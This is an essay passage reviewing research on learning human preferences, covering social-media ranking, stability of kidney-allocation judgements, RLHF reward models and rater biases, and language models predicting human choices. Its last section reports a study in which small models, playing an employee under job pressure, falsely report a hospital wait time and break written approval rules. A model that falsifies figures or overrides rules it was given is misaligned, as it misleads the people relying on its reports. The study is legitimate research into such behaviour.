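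Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what people engage with and what they say they want. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets higher if it predicted that people would reply to them, share them or linger over them. For every tweet, users said whether they wanted to see others like it.

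Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. But people liked the tweets it selected only slightly more than the most recent ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they liked the political tweets it selected less (by 0.18). The algorithm also selected tweets that were angrier (by 0.47) and more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24).

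Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's tweets, about twenty in all, by what the user had said they wanted to see. The top ten contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's ten. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. This suggests that people mainly wanted to see fewer attacks on their own side, though there may also have been few civil tweets from opponents among the twenty, half of which the algorithm had picked. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people's stated preferences are free of the biases in their behaviour. The survey also didn't ask people what they thought they should see.

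Most users never answer surveys, so Milli's 2022 work on Twitter uses one explicit signal, clicking "See less often" on a tweet, to interpret all the others. Milli assumes that nobody who does this values the tweet, and uses that assumption and the records of millions of users to estimate how strongly other actions indicate that someone values a tweet. Sharing a tweet turns out to be stronger evidence than replying to it, and replying is stronger evidence than clicking on it. This order is plausible, but it depends on the starting assumption and on several others, such as that people value tweets picked at random less than tweets picked by the algorithm. The starting assumption can fail, for example when someone clicks "See less often" on reports of a war that she thinks she ought to follow.

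### Who should get the kidney

Researchers at Duke University and elsewhere have studied how to choose which patient receives a transplant, a decision for which people's judgements are almost the only evidence. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. to hear that a donor had died, and who had to decide which of his patients would benefit. They propose using AI to help people in his position avoid errors caused by ignorance, confusion and bias. The target is therefore an idealised judgement, and the method combines moral principles with what researchers learn from people's answers.

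It would help if people gave the same answer twice. To find out whether they do, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and repeated six of the pairs in every session. One of the difficult pairs in the second study was:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
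| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependants | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly hours of work possible afterwards | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

Participants chose A 53% of the time. On average, each person gave their own more common answer 86% of the time, compared with at least 99% for the easy pairs. This figure can't fall below 50%, because it counts whichever answer the person gave more often, so the answers were less stable than 86% might suggest. If someone gives their less common answer 14% of the time, independently on each occasion, two of their answers will disagree about 24% of the time.

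After each choice in the second study, a window showed participants which patient they were about to give the kidney to and let them go back. They went back in fewer than 2% of cases. So people who would choose the other patient on another day rarely saw their choice as a mistake when they made it, and a system that only asked them to confirm it would miss nearly all of the instability.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. People departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They did so more often when the two patients were nearly equal by the person's own standards, as the softmax rule predicts. Errors on such close pairs do limited harm, because the person sees little difference between the patients.

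Other changes are harder to interpret. Some participants considered fewer features as the sessions went on. If they were tired and looked only at the most important facts, a system should use their earlier answers. If they had worked out what mattered to them, it should use the later ones. Both explanations fit the same choices. The least stable participants kept changing how much weight they gave to each feature, and the error rates of models trained on an individual's own answers were about 16 percentage points higher for them than for the most stable participants. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices.

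But asking people for reasons can change their judgement. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews in which four people changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while explaining their view, two of them when an interviewer asked why a patient's dependants should matter. The later judgements may well be better, since these people had presumably thought harder about them.

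*Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, by Chan, Doyle and colleagues, describes an experiment that produced a less welcome kind of change. Participants answered 14 questions and then received an assessment of their moral outlook, supposedly from an AI but actually random. Those who read that they would care more about life expectancy went on to favour patients with a higher life expectancy, though they had learned nothing about the patients or themselves. An observer who saw only their later choices would have thought the assessment was accurate.

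### When the judgement and the choice conflict

With more evidence, a system can infer that a woman thinks she should go to the café but usually buys a doughnut. It still has to decide whether to act on her judgement or her usual choice.

The main argument for her judgement is that it takes more into account. At the door of the shop she responds to the smell of the doughnuts, whereas her judgement also covers how she will feel at three o'clock. She may also have asked for help keeping to it, by paying for the bus or hiding the biscuits. In a related argument about ethics, Kennedy thinks AI systems shouldn't learn human values from people's general behaviour or from social media, because so much of both contradicts the values people hold.

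People don't always side with their judgement, though. An overworked lawyer might book a holiday she can't cancel because she knows that, when the week comes, she will judge it best to stay at her desk.

The obvious objection to serving the judgement is that it is paternalistic, because a machine would be deciding that a woman who wants a doughnut doesn't really want it. In *The artificial moral advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu answer a similar worry about an AI that gives moral advice. They argue that their advisor would respect the user's autonomy, and even increase it, because it would be consistent and impartial but work from the user's own principles. Kennedy's proposed assistant also leaves the decision to the user. It checks her plan against ethical values and asks about things she may have overlooked, such as whether a product contains disposable plastic.

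This answers the objection well when a system gives advice, which is what someone needs if she has overlooked something. But advice does little for the smoker, who already agrees that she should stop. To help her, a system would have to act, for example by refusing to order cigarettes, and the objection is stronger in that case.

It has much less force if she chose the restriction herself. Suppose an assistant plans lunch for someone who is equally likely to be the tempted diner or the doughnut lover from the table of streets. It can always keep her away from doughnuts, never do so, or ask her in the morning which street she would like:

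| What the assistant does | Value if she is tempted | Value if she loves doughnuts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always avoids doughnuts | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Never avoids them | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Asks her in the morning | 10 | 12 | 11 |

Asking is best because she knows which of the two people she is and the assistant doesn't. The averages put the two people's values on a common scale, which can't be justified from their choices. But asking is at least as good as the alternatives in both columns, so this conclusion doesn't depend on the averages. Asking also ensures that she has agreed to any restriction.

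The argument fails if she doesn't foresee the temptation. A naive diner says in the morning that she would like the street with both, and ends up with a doughnut worth 4. The assistant could do better for her only by overruling her, and it would need strong evidence that she is naive and doesn't simply love doughnuts. A milder remedy is to show her what happened the last ten times she chose that street and then ask again. If she still wants to go, the stakes at lunch are too low to justify overruling her. The stakes are higher for a gambler about to bet his rent, but even then a delay he agreed to in advance is easier to defend than a ban.

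Her judgement may also be a worse guide than her choices, as it was for Huckleberry Finn. The re-ranked tweets are a smaller, modern example, since ranking by people's stated preferences reduced the hostility they saw towards their own side but not towards the other. In private life, people often judge by standards they picked up from others and never examined. A man who thinks he should read serious novels, but has happily read detective stories for thirty years, may be choosing well and feeling guilty for no good reason.

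A choice deserves more weight against a judgement when it is steady across moods and places, the person doesn't regret it afterwards, and she can't say what is wrong with it except that people disapprove. The doughnut habit would count for less if she bought doughnuts only when she was tired and felt worse every time. None of these signs is conclusive, and regret can mislead, as Huck's guilt about protecting Jim shows. But a system can use them together to decide when to stop pressing someone to live up to a judgement.

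Sometimes neither the judgement nor the choice is right, because the person has no settled view. Critics of purified preferences raised this objection, and it may apply to some participants in the kidney studies. A system that treated one of their answers as their real preference would be making the decision for them.

### Preferences that form along the way

So far, the system has had to find out what someone prefers and then serve it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think this picture is wrong because people partly form their preferences through the interaction itself. For example, people look more favourably on a medical treatment if they hear how many patients survive it than if they hear how many die, though the two figures contain the same information. A system that recommends, asks and reminds every day for years will inevitably change what its users want. Kanwal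 and Tran therefore ask which changes a system may bring about, and suggest five limits:

- It shouldn't create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants and her longer-term goals and values.
- Looking back at the end, she shouldn't think that some readily available alternative would have been better.
- It shouldn't shift her preferences too far or too fast, compared with how they would otherwise have developed.
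- It shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The first two are easy to satisfy in the wrong way. A system could end the smoker's inner conflict by wearing down her wish to quit, and if it did this well enough, she would look back on a lifetime of smoking with approval. The third limit is meant to prevent this, but it needs a baseline. If the baseline is what would have happened without the system, the smoker would have stayed addicted, so helping her lose her taste for cigarettes counts as influence to be kept small. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this and say that any version of their approach needs further normative commitments about which changes are improvements.

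Doing nothing isn't a satisfactory solution. Kanwal and Tran discuss an earlier proposal that a system should act only if the result would be at least as good as inaction under every preference the person might come to have. Almost any useful action fails this test. Helping the smoker quit would fail, because a future self who had decided that smoking was worth it would prefer that the system had done nothing.

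Their view also affects how an observer should interpret the evidence. Suppose an app has told the woman with the doughnut habit for six months that she is the sort of person who eats at vegetarian cafés. She might now say "I should go to the café" with probability 0.9 whichever hypothesis is true, as she might in an office where vegetarian food is respectable. The remark would then not be evidence of what she prefers, but the app's designers could easily mistake it for proof that they had been right about her. They would learn more from what she said before she installed the app.

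## What systems trained on human feedback learn

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers show raters two chatbot answers to the same request and ask them to pick the better one. The developers then fit a *reward model*, a program that scores answers, so that its scores predict the raters' picks. Finally, they train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

The scores come from the softmax rule. If 75% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the reliability parameter is 1, the best fit gives A a score ln(75/25) = 1.10 higher than B's. The method treats a rater's quick click as a noisy report of what she values, so an error that most raters share affects the scores in the same way as a value they share.

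Horter and colleagues illustrate the problem with a well-known puzzle about Linda, who is outspoken and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. People have to say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. A reward model fitted to their picks would score the wrong answer higher, and recruiting more raters wouldn't help.

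### Giving suspect answers less weight

Horter and colleagues try to correct such errors by letting the reliability parameter β vary from one comparison to the next. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The parameter is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. For example, if θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a comparison with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.8 gets 0.05. A rater who gets the Linda puzzle right keeps nearly all her influence, because D depends on the chosen answer as well as the question.

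β can't be negative, so a suspect comparison counts for little but never counts as evidence for the opposite answer. Suppose three raters pick the biased answer for every one who picks the correct answer. The reward model will then favour the correct answer only if that rater's β is more than three times as large as the others'. In the example it is about 20 times as large.

Horter and colleagues tested this on a set of about 29,000 questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias. They used simulated raters, who preferred the biased answer three times out of four:

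| Language model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training on the feedback | 42.4% |
| Trained with the same β for every comparison | About 1.7% |
| Trained with a β that depends on the suspected bias | 67.6% |

The improvement depended on how accurately the judge detected each bias. The share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that it detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four that it detected with less than 55% accuracy. The judge also got some biases consistently backwards, which the researchers corrected using 20 labelled examples of each bias.

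Every question in this test had a right answer, so the researchers could tell when the judge was wrong. When raters compare two replies to a smoker who wonders whether quitting is worth the misery, there is no answer key, and the judge's view of what counts as a bias becomes a normative assumption. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That is a good reply for the Linda problem, but a weaker one for rules such as independence, which some people in experiments understood and still chose to break.

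### What raters expect the system to do

A rater who reasons well can still mislead developers if she is wrong about what the system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The short road is better for a perfect driver, so a rater who believes the car drives perfectly would prefer it. A car that learns this preference but steers imperfectly may go over the edge.

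Dandekar and colleagues propose that a rater comparing clips of a car values each action by how she expects that car to drive afterwards, and then chooses between the clips by the softmax rule. Common models instead assume either that raters consider only what happens in the clip, or that they expect perfect driving afterwards. In the paper's simplest case, a safe action is worth 0, while a risky one leads to a further choice that either gains or loses 10. If the system would make the winning choice 40% of the time, the risky action is worth −2. A rater who thinks the system always wins would value the risky action at 10 and recommend it.

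This is much like Professor Procrastinate's problem. A rater who assumes perfect driving reasons like a possibilist, while one who considers what the car will do reasons like an actualist. The actualist's answers are usually more useful for training. Dandekar and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions such as error-free answers, a mistake of size δ in the rater's estimate of an action's value lowers the trained system's performance by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight the system gives to the future. When γ is 0.9, the loss is at most ten times the rater's mistake.

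The effect was modest in their simulations and didn't always go in the expected direction. When a simulated agent moved at random half the time, it averaged −7.4 points if the raters knew this and −8.5 if they thought it never moved at random. But when it moved at random 10% of the time, it scored 1.5 points if the raters knew this and 3.1 if they thought it never did.

An experiment also tested whether real people's beliefs affect their ratings. Participants compared pairs of driving clips and chose either the faster or the more cautious one. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. The final analysis covered 46 people per group, out of 259 recruited, and included only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution somewhat more than those who had seen good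 driving. Neither group differed significantly from the third, so the study is better evidence that beliefs matter than of how much they matter. A reward model that didn't account for the introductory videos would represent the difference as one in people's values.

### Changing the raters to fit the model

The opposite approach is to keep the model the same and change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, considers two main ways to judge a sequence of actions. One is to add up its rewards, and the other is to measure how far each decision fell short of the best one available. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins does very well by the first standard but badly by the second, because the ticket was a poor bet.

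Participants compared routes for a delivery vehicle in a simple game. The vehicle lost a point for every move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers tried three ways of getting people to follow a chosen standard:

| What they changed | People per group | Judging by rewards | Judging by decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each route's score on the chosen standard | 39 to 43 | Closer fit | Closer fit |
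| Taught people to apply the standard | 10 | Closer fit | Closer fit |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Closer fit | No significant change |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Rewording the question is by far the easiest of the three changes, but its effects were small. Teaching had larger effects but was tiring. When people learned to judge by decisions in one game and then rated paths in another, the lesson made no significant difference to their ratings.

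People who had learned to judge by rewards gave answers that matched the model more closely, but the reward functions inferred from their answers worked worse than those inferred from untrained people's answers.

Training raters or rewording the question might change the judgement that developers want to record. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer that they don't try to alter what a person values, only how she uses her values to choose between clips. That is a fair description of their experiments, but only because they supplied the values themselves, by teaching everyone a game's points system before asking them to rate routes in it. A rater who compares two replies to a grieving widow has no points system, and she may be working out what she thinks as she answers. Asking her which reply shows better decision-making may lead her to form a different opinion than asking her which she prefers.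 Researchers could check for this by asking trained and untrained raters the neutral question a month later.

The paper compares feedback to a survey, in which the wording affects the answers. It cites research in which people who knew they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgements to teach it norms they wanted it to have. A rater might enjoy a sarcastic reply but mark it down because she thinks chatbots should be polite. Her rating then reflects what she thinks the chatbot should do, and a developer would be wrong to treat it as a sign of what she enjoys.

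### The car that never swerved left

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which human feedback seems to have taught a driving agent the wrong ethics. They wrote 200 emergency scenarios in which a car must stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The agent was supposed to learn to hit as few pedestrians as possible. Two raters with no training in ethics compared pairs of outcomes and chose the more ethically appropriate one, and most of the agent's reward came from their choices.

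The agent trained on human feedback followed the rule in 42.5% of test cases. An agent trained without human feedback, on a reward the researchers had designed, reached a peak accuracy of 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters favoured self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the agent learned ethics as people practise it rather than as philosophers define it.

Even if they are right about the raters, "practise" is the wrong word, because the raters were giving moral judgements about imaginary cases, not driving. An agent that copied the raters would have learned what they approve of. When Bonnefon and colleagues asked people which driverless car they would buy, people leaned towards one that protects its passengers. An agent that learned from people's practice might therefore be less self-sacrificing.

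A more mundane explanation is that the reward model failed. The agent never swerved left in the 200 scenarios, although this was the correct action in 100 of them, so its overall accuracy could not exceed 50%. Mbrice and colleagues suggest that the raters disliked active intervention, but that dislike should count equally against swerving right, which the agent did. Self-sacrifice could explain the pattern if swerving right usually endangered the passengers and swerving left didn't. The paper gives no breakdown that would show this, and it doesn't report how often the raters preferred each action. According to one caption, the reward model overfit to "human preference noise", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it faithfully learned the raters' ethics.

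The 90.3% result shows that the agent could learn the rule, so the problem arose in the feedback process, which includes both the raters and the reward model. The researchers also trained an agent on a different rule, which was to always stay on course, and it succeeded. This is a weak check, because an agent that ignored the scene would have succeeded too. A better check would replace the raters with a program that always prefers the outcome with fewer casualties. If the agent still never swerved left, the reward model would be at fault. If its accuracy rose to about 90%, the raters' preferences would be the likely cause. Until someone runs that test, a faulty reward model seems the better explanation for why the agent never swerved left.

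### Predicting what people would do

Someone who asks a language model what people will do may get an answer closer to what people should do. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared predictions from models such as GPT-4o, which are now well out of date, with a large set of human decisions. The predictions were closer to expected value theory, which multiplies each prize by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. By that theory, everyone should prefer an even chance of £100 to a certain £45, though many people would take the £45.

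Liu and colleagues also asked the models to infer from people's choices what they wanted. On this task, the models' inferences correlated highly with those made by people, because people, like the models, tend to assume that others are rational. The models had apparently learned how people expect each other to behave.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, investigated whether later training contributes to the problem. They compared 120 pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and a version that its developers had trained further, typically with human feedback. The main test covered 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as bargaining over a sum of money. For each pair and type of game, the researchers recorded which model's predictions correlated better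 with what people did:

| Decisions | Base model better | Further-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Games with one round | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The same reversal appeared within bargaining games, where the further-trained models did better in the first round, by 61 to 32, but the base models won from the second round on, by 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues think this is because people begin to retaliate, return favours and act on reputations, which raters may not approve of in a chatbot's answers. When the researchers told the models to predict what a human would do, which they tried in two kinds of game, the base models still won by 105 to 3.

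Shapira and colleagues explain how feedback could have this effect with a standard result about such training:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / temperature)

The temperature controls how far training can move the model from where it started. Suppose a base model gives a 60% chance that a player accepts a low offer and a 40% chance that she rejects it out of spite. If acceptance earns 1 more unit of reward than rejection and the temperature is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of acceptance by e² ≈ 7.4. The predicted chance of rejection falls from 40% to about 8%, even though the player hasn't changed.

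The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, partly because the paper uses "normative" for two different things. Raters approve of fairness and cooperation, but in the one-round games the further-trained models moved closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which each player does what is best for herself given what the others do. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, that means betraying the other player. A preference for approved behaviour can't easily explain this shift, but familiarity with textbook answers might.

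The lottery result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding because the two papers make different comparisons. A further-trained model can exaggerate people's rationality and still predict their choices better than its base version does.

*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) suggests that models can wrongly treat people's biased behaviour as a sign of what they prefer. It also suggests that published studies of human biases could make models more biased by adding descriptions of biased choices to the text that models imitate.

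A model that makes rational choices does not necessarily predict people's choices well. According to *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reason before answering choose more rationally than those that don't, which may make them worse stand-ins for people in simulations. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) find that more advanced models give more human-like answers to questions about preferences but often give rational answers to questions about beliefs. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks a model three separate questions about the same situation: whether it is right to report someone, whether people do report, and what the model itself would do.

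### When a model acts against its own answer

A language model's judgment about what someone should choose can conflict with what it chooses itself. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measures how often this happens by giving a model each scenario twice, in separate conversations. In one, the model says which option a person in the story should choose. In the other, the model is that person and has to choose from the same options. A scenario shows a gap if the model judges one option right but usually chooses another that breaks a moral norm.

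In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes. The hospital will get a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers, if the figure is below 30. OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, consistently said that Dana should report 38 minutes. When it played Dana, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 attempts.

Each scenario also had a version without the pressure, in which mundane details replaced the bonus and the threat to jobs. In a further test, the model's instructions ordered it to break the norm, to check that the method could detect a large gap:

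| Condition | How often OLMo-3 acted against its judgement |
|---|---|
| Pressure removed | 10% |
| Pressure | 19% |
| Orders to break the norm | 58% |

So about half of the gap under pressure appears without pressure. One likely reason is that the model reasoned in writing before it judged but had to act by giving a single letter. The 19% is not a rate for moral decisions in general, because Reblitz-Richardson selected scenarios where the model was at least sometimes willing to break the norm.

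Rewording a question changed the option OLMo-3 recommended 30% of the time. This instability could create a false gap, so the study also measured the probability the model gave to each option, which is a more sensitive measure. By that measure, pressure widened the gap by 5.4 percentage points, and by 7.9 points in the scenarios where the recommendation stayed the same under every rewording. If unstable judgements had produced the effect, it should have been smaller in those scenarios.

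Reblitz-Richardson then compared five models on a broader set of 586 scenarios, again using probabilities:

| Model | How much pressure widened the gap |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, trained by Meta | 2.8 points |
| OLMo-3 | 1.8 points |
| Tulu 3 | 0.1 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B, without its usual reasoning | −0.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 | −0.8 points |

The last three figures are indistinguishable from zero. Meta's model and Tulu 3 started from the same base model, so the difference between them must come from their later training, though the study doesn't show which part. All five models are small (7 to 21 billion parameters), so the results may not carry over to the much larger models most people use.

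Llama-3.1 was 35 percentage points less likely to choose the norm-breaking option when it had to reason about what was at stake before acting than when it had to write a summary of similar length. The difference was 8 points for OLMo-3, but its reasoning usually reached the length limit before it finished. Reasoning also made norm-breaking less likely when there was no pressure, so it doesn't work only by helping a model resist pressure.

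Following the norm was nearly always the less harmful choice in these scenarios, so Reblitz-Richardson added 264 others, written by two language models, in which obeying a written approval rule would let an absent person come to harm. GPT-OSS-20B openly broke the rule to protect that person in 54% of cases without reasoning and 25% with reasoning. In most of the other cases it either followed the rule or contacted the person in charge, which would have been too late to prevent the harm. Its separately stated judgements mostly agreed with the choices it made after reasoning. Like Huckleberry Finn, the model was more likely to protect someone when it didn't act on its considered judgement. Reblitz-Richardson, the only human to review any of these scenarios, chose to break the rule in nine out of ten.
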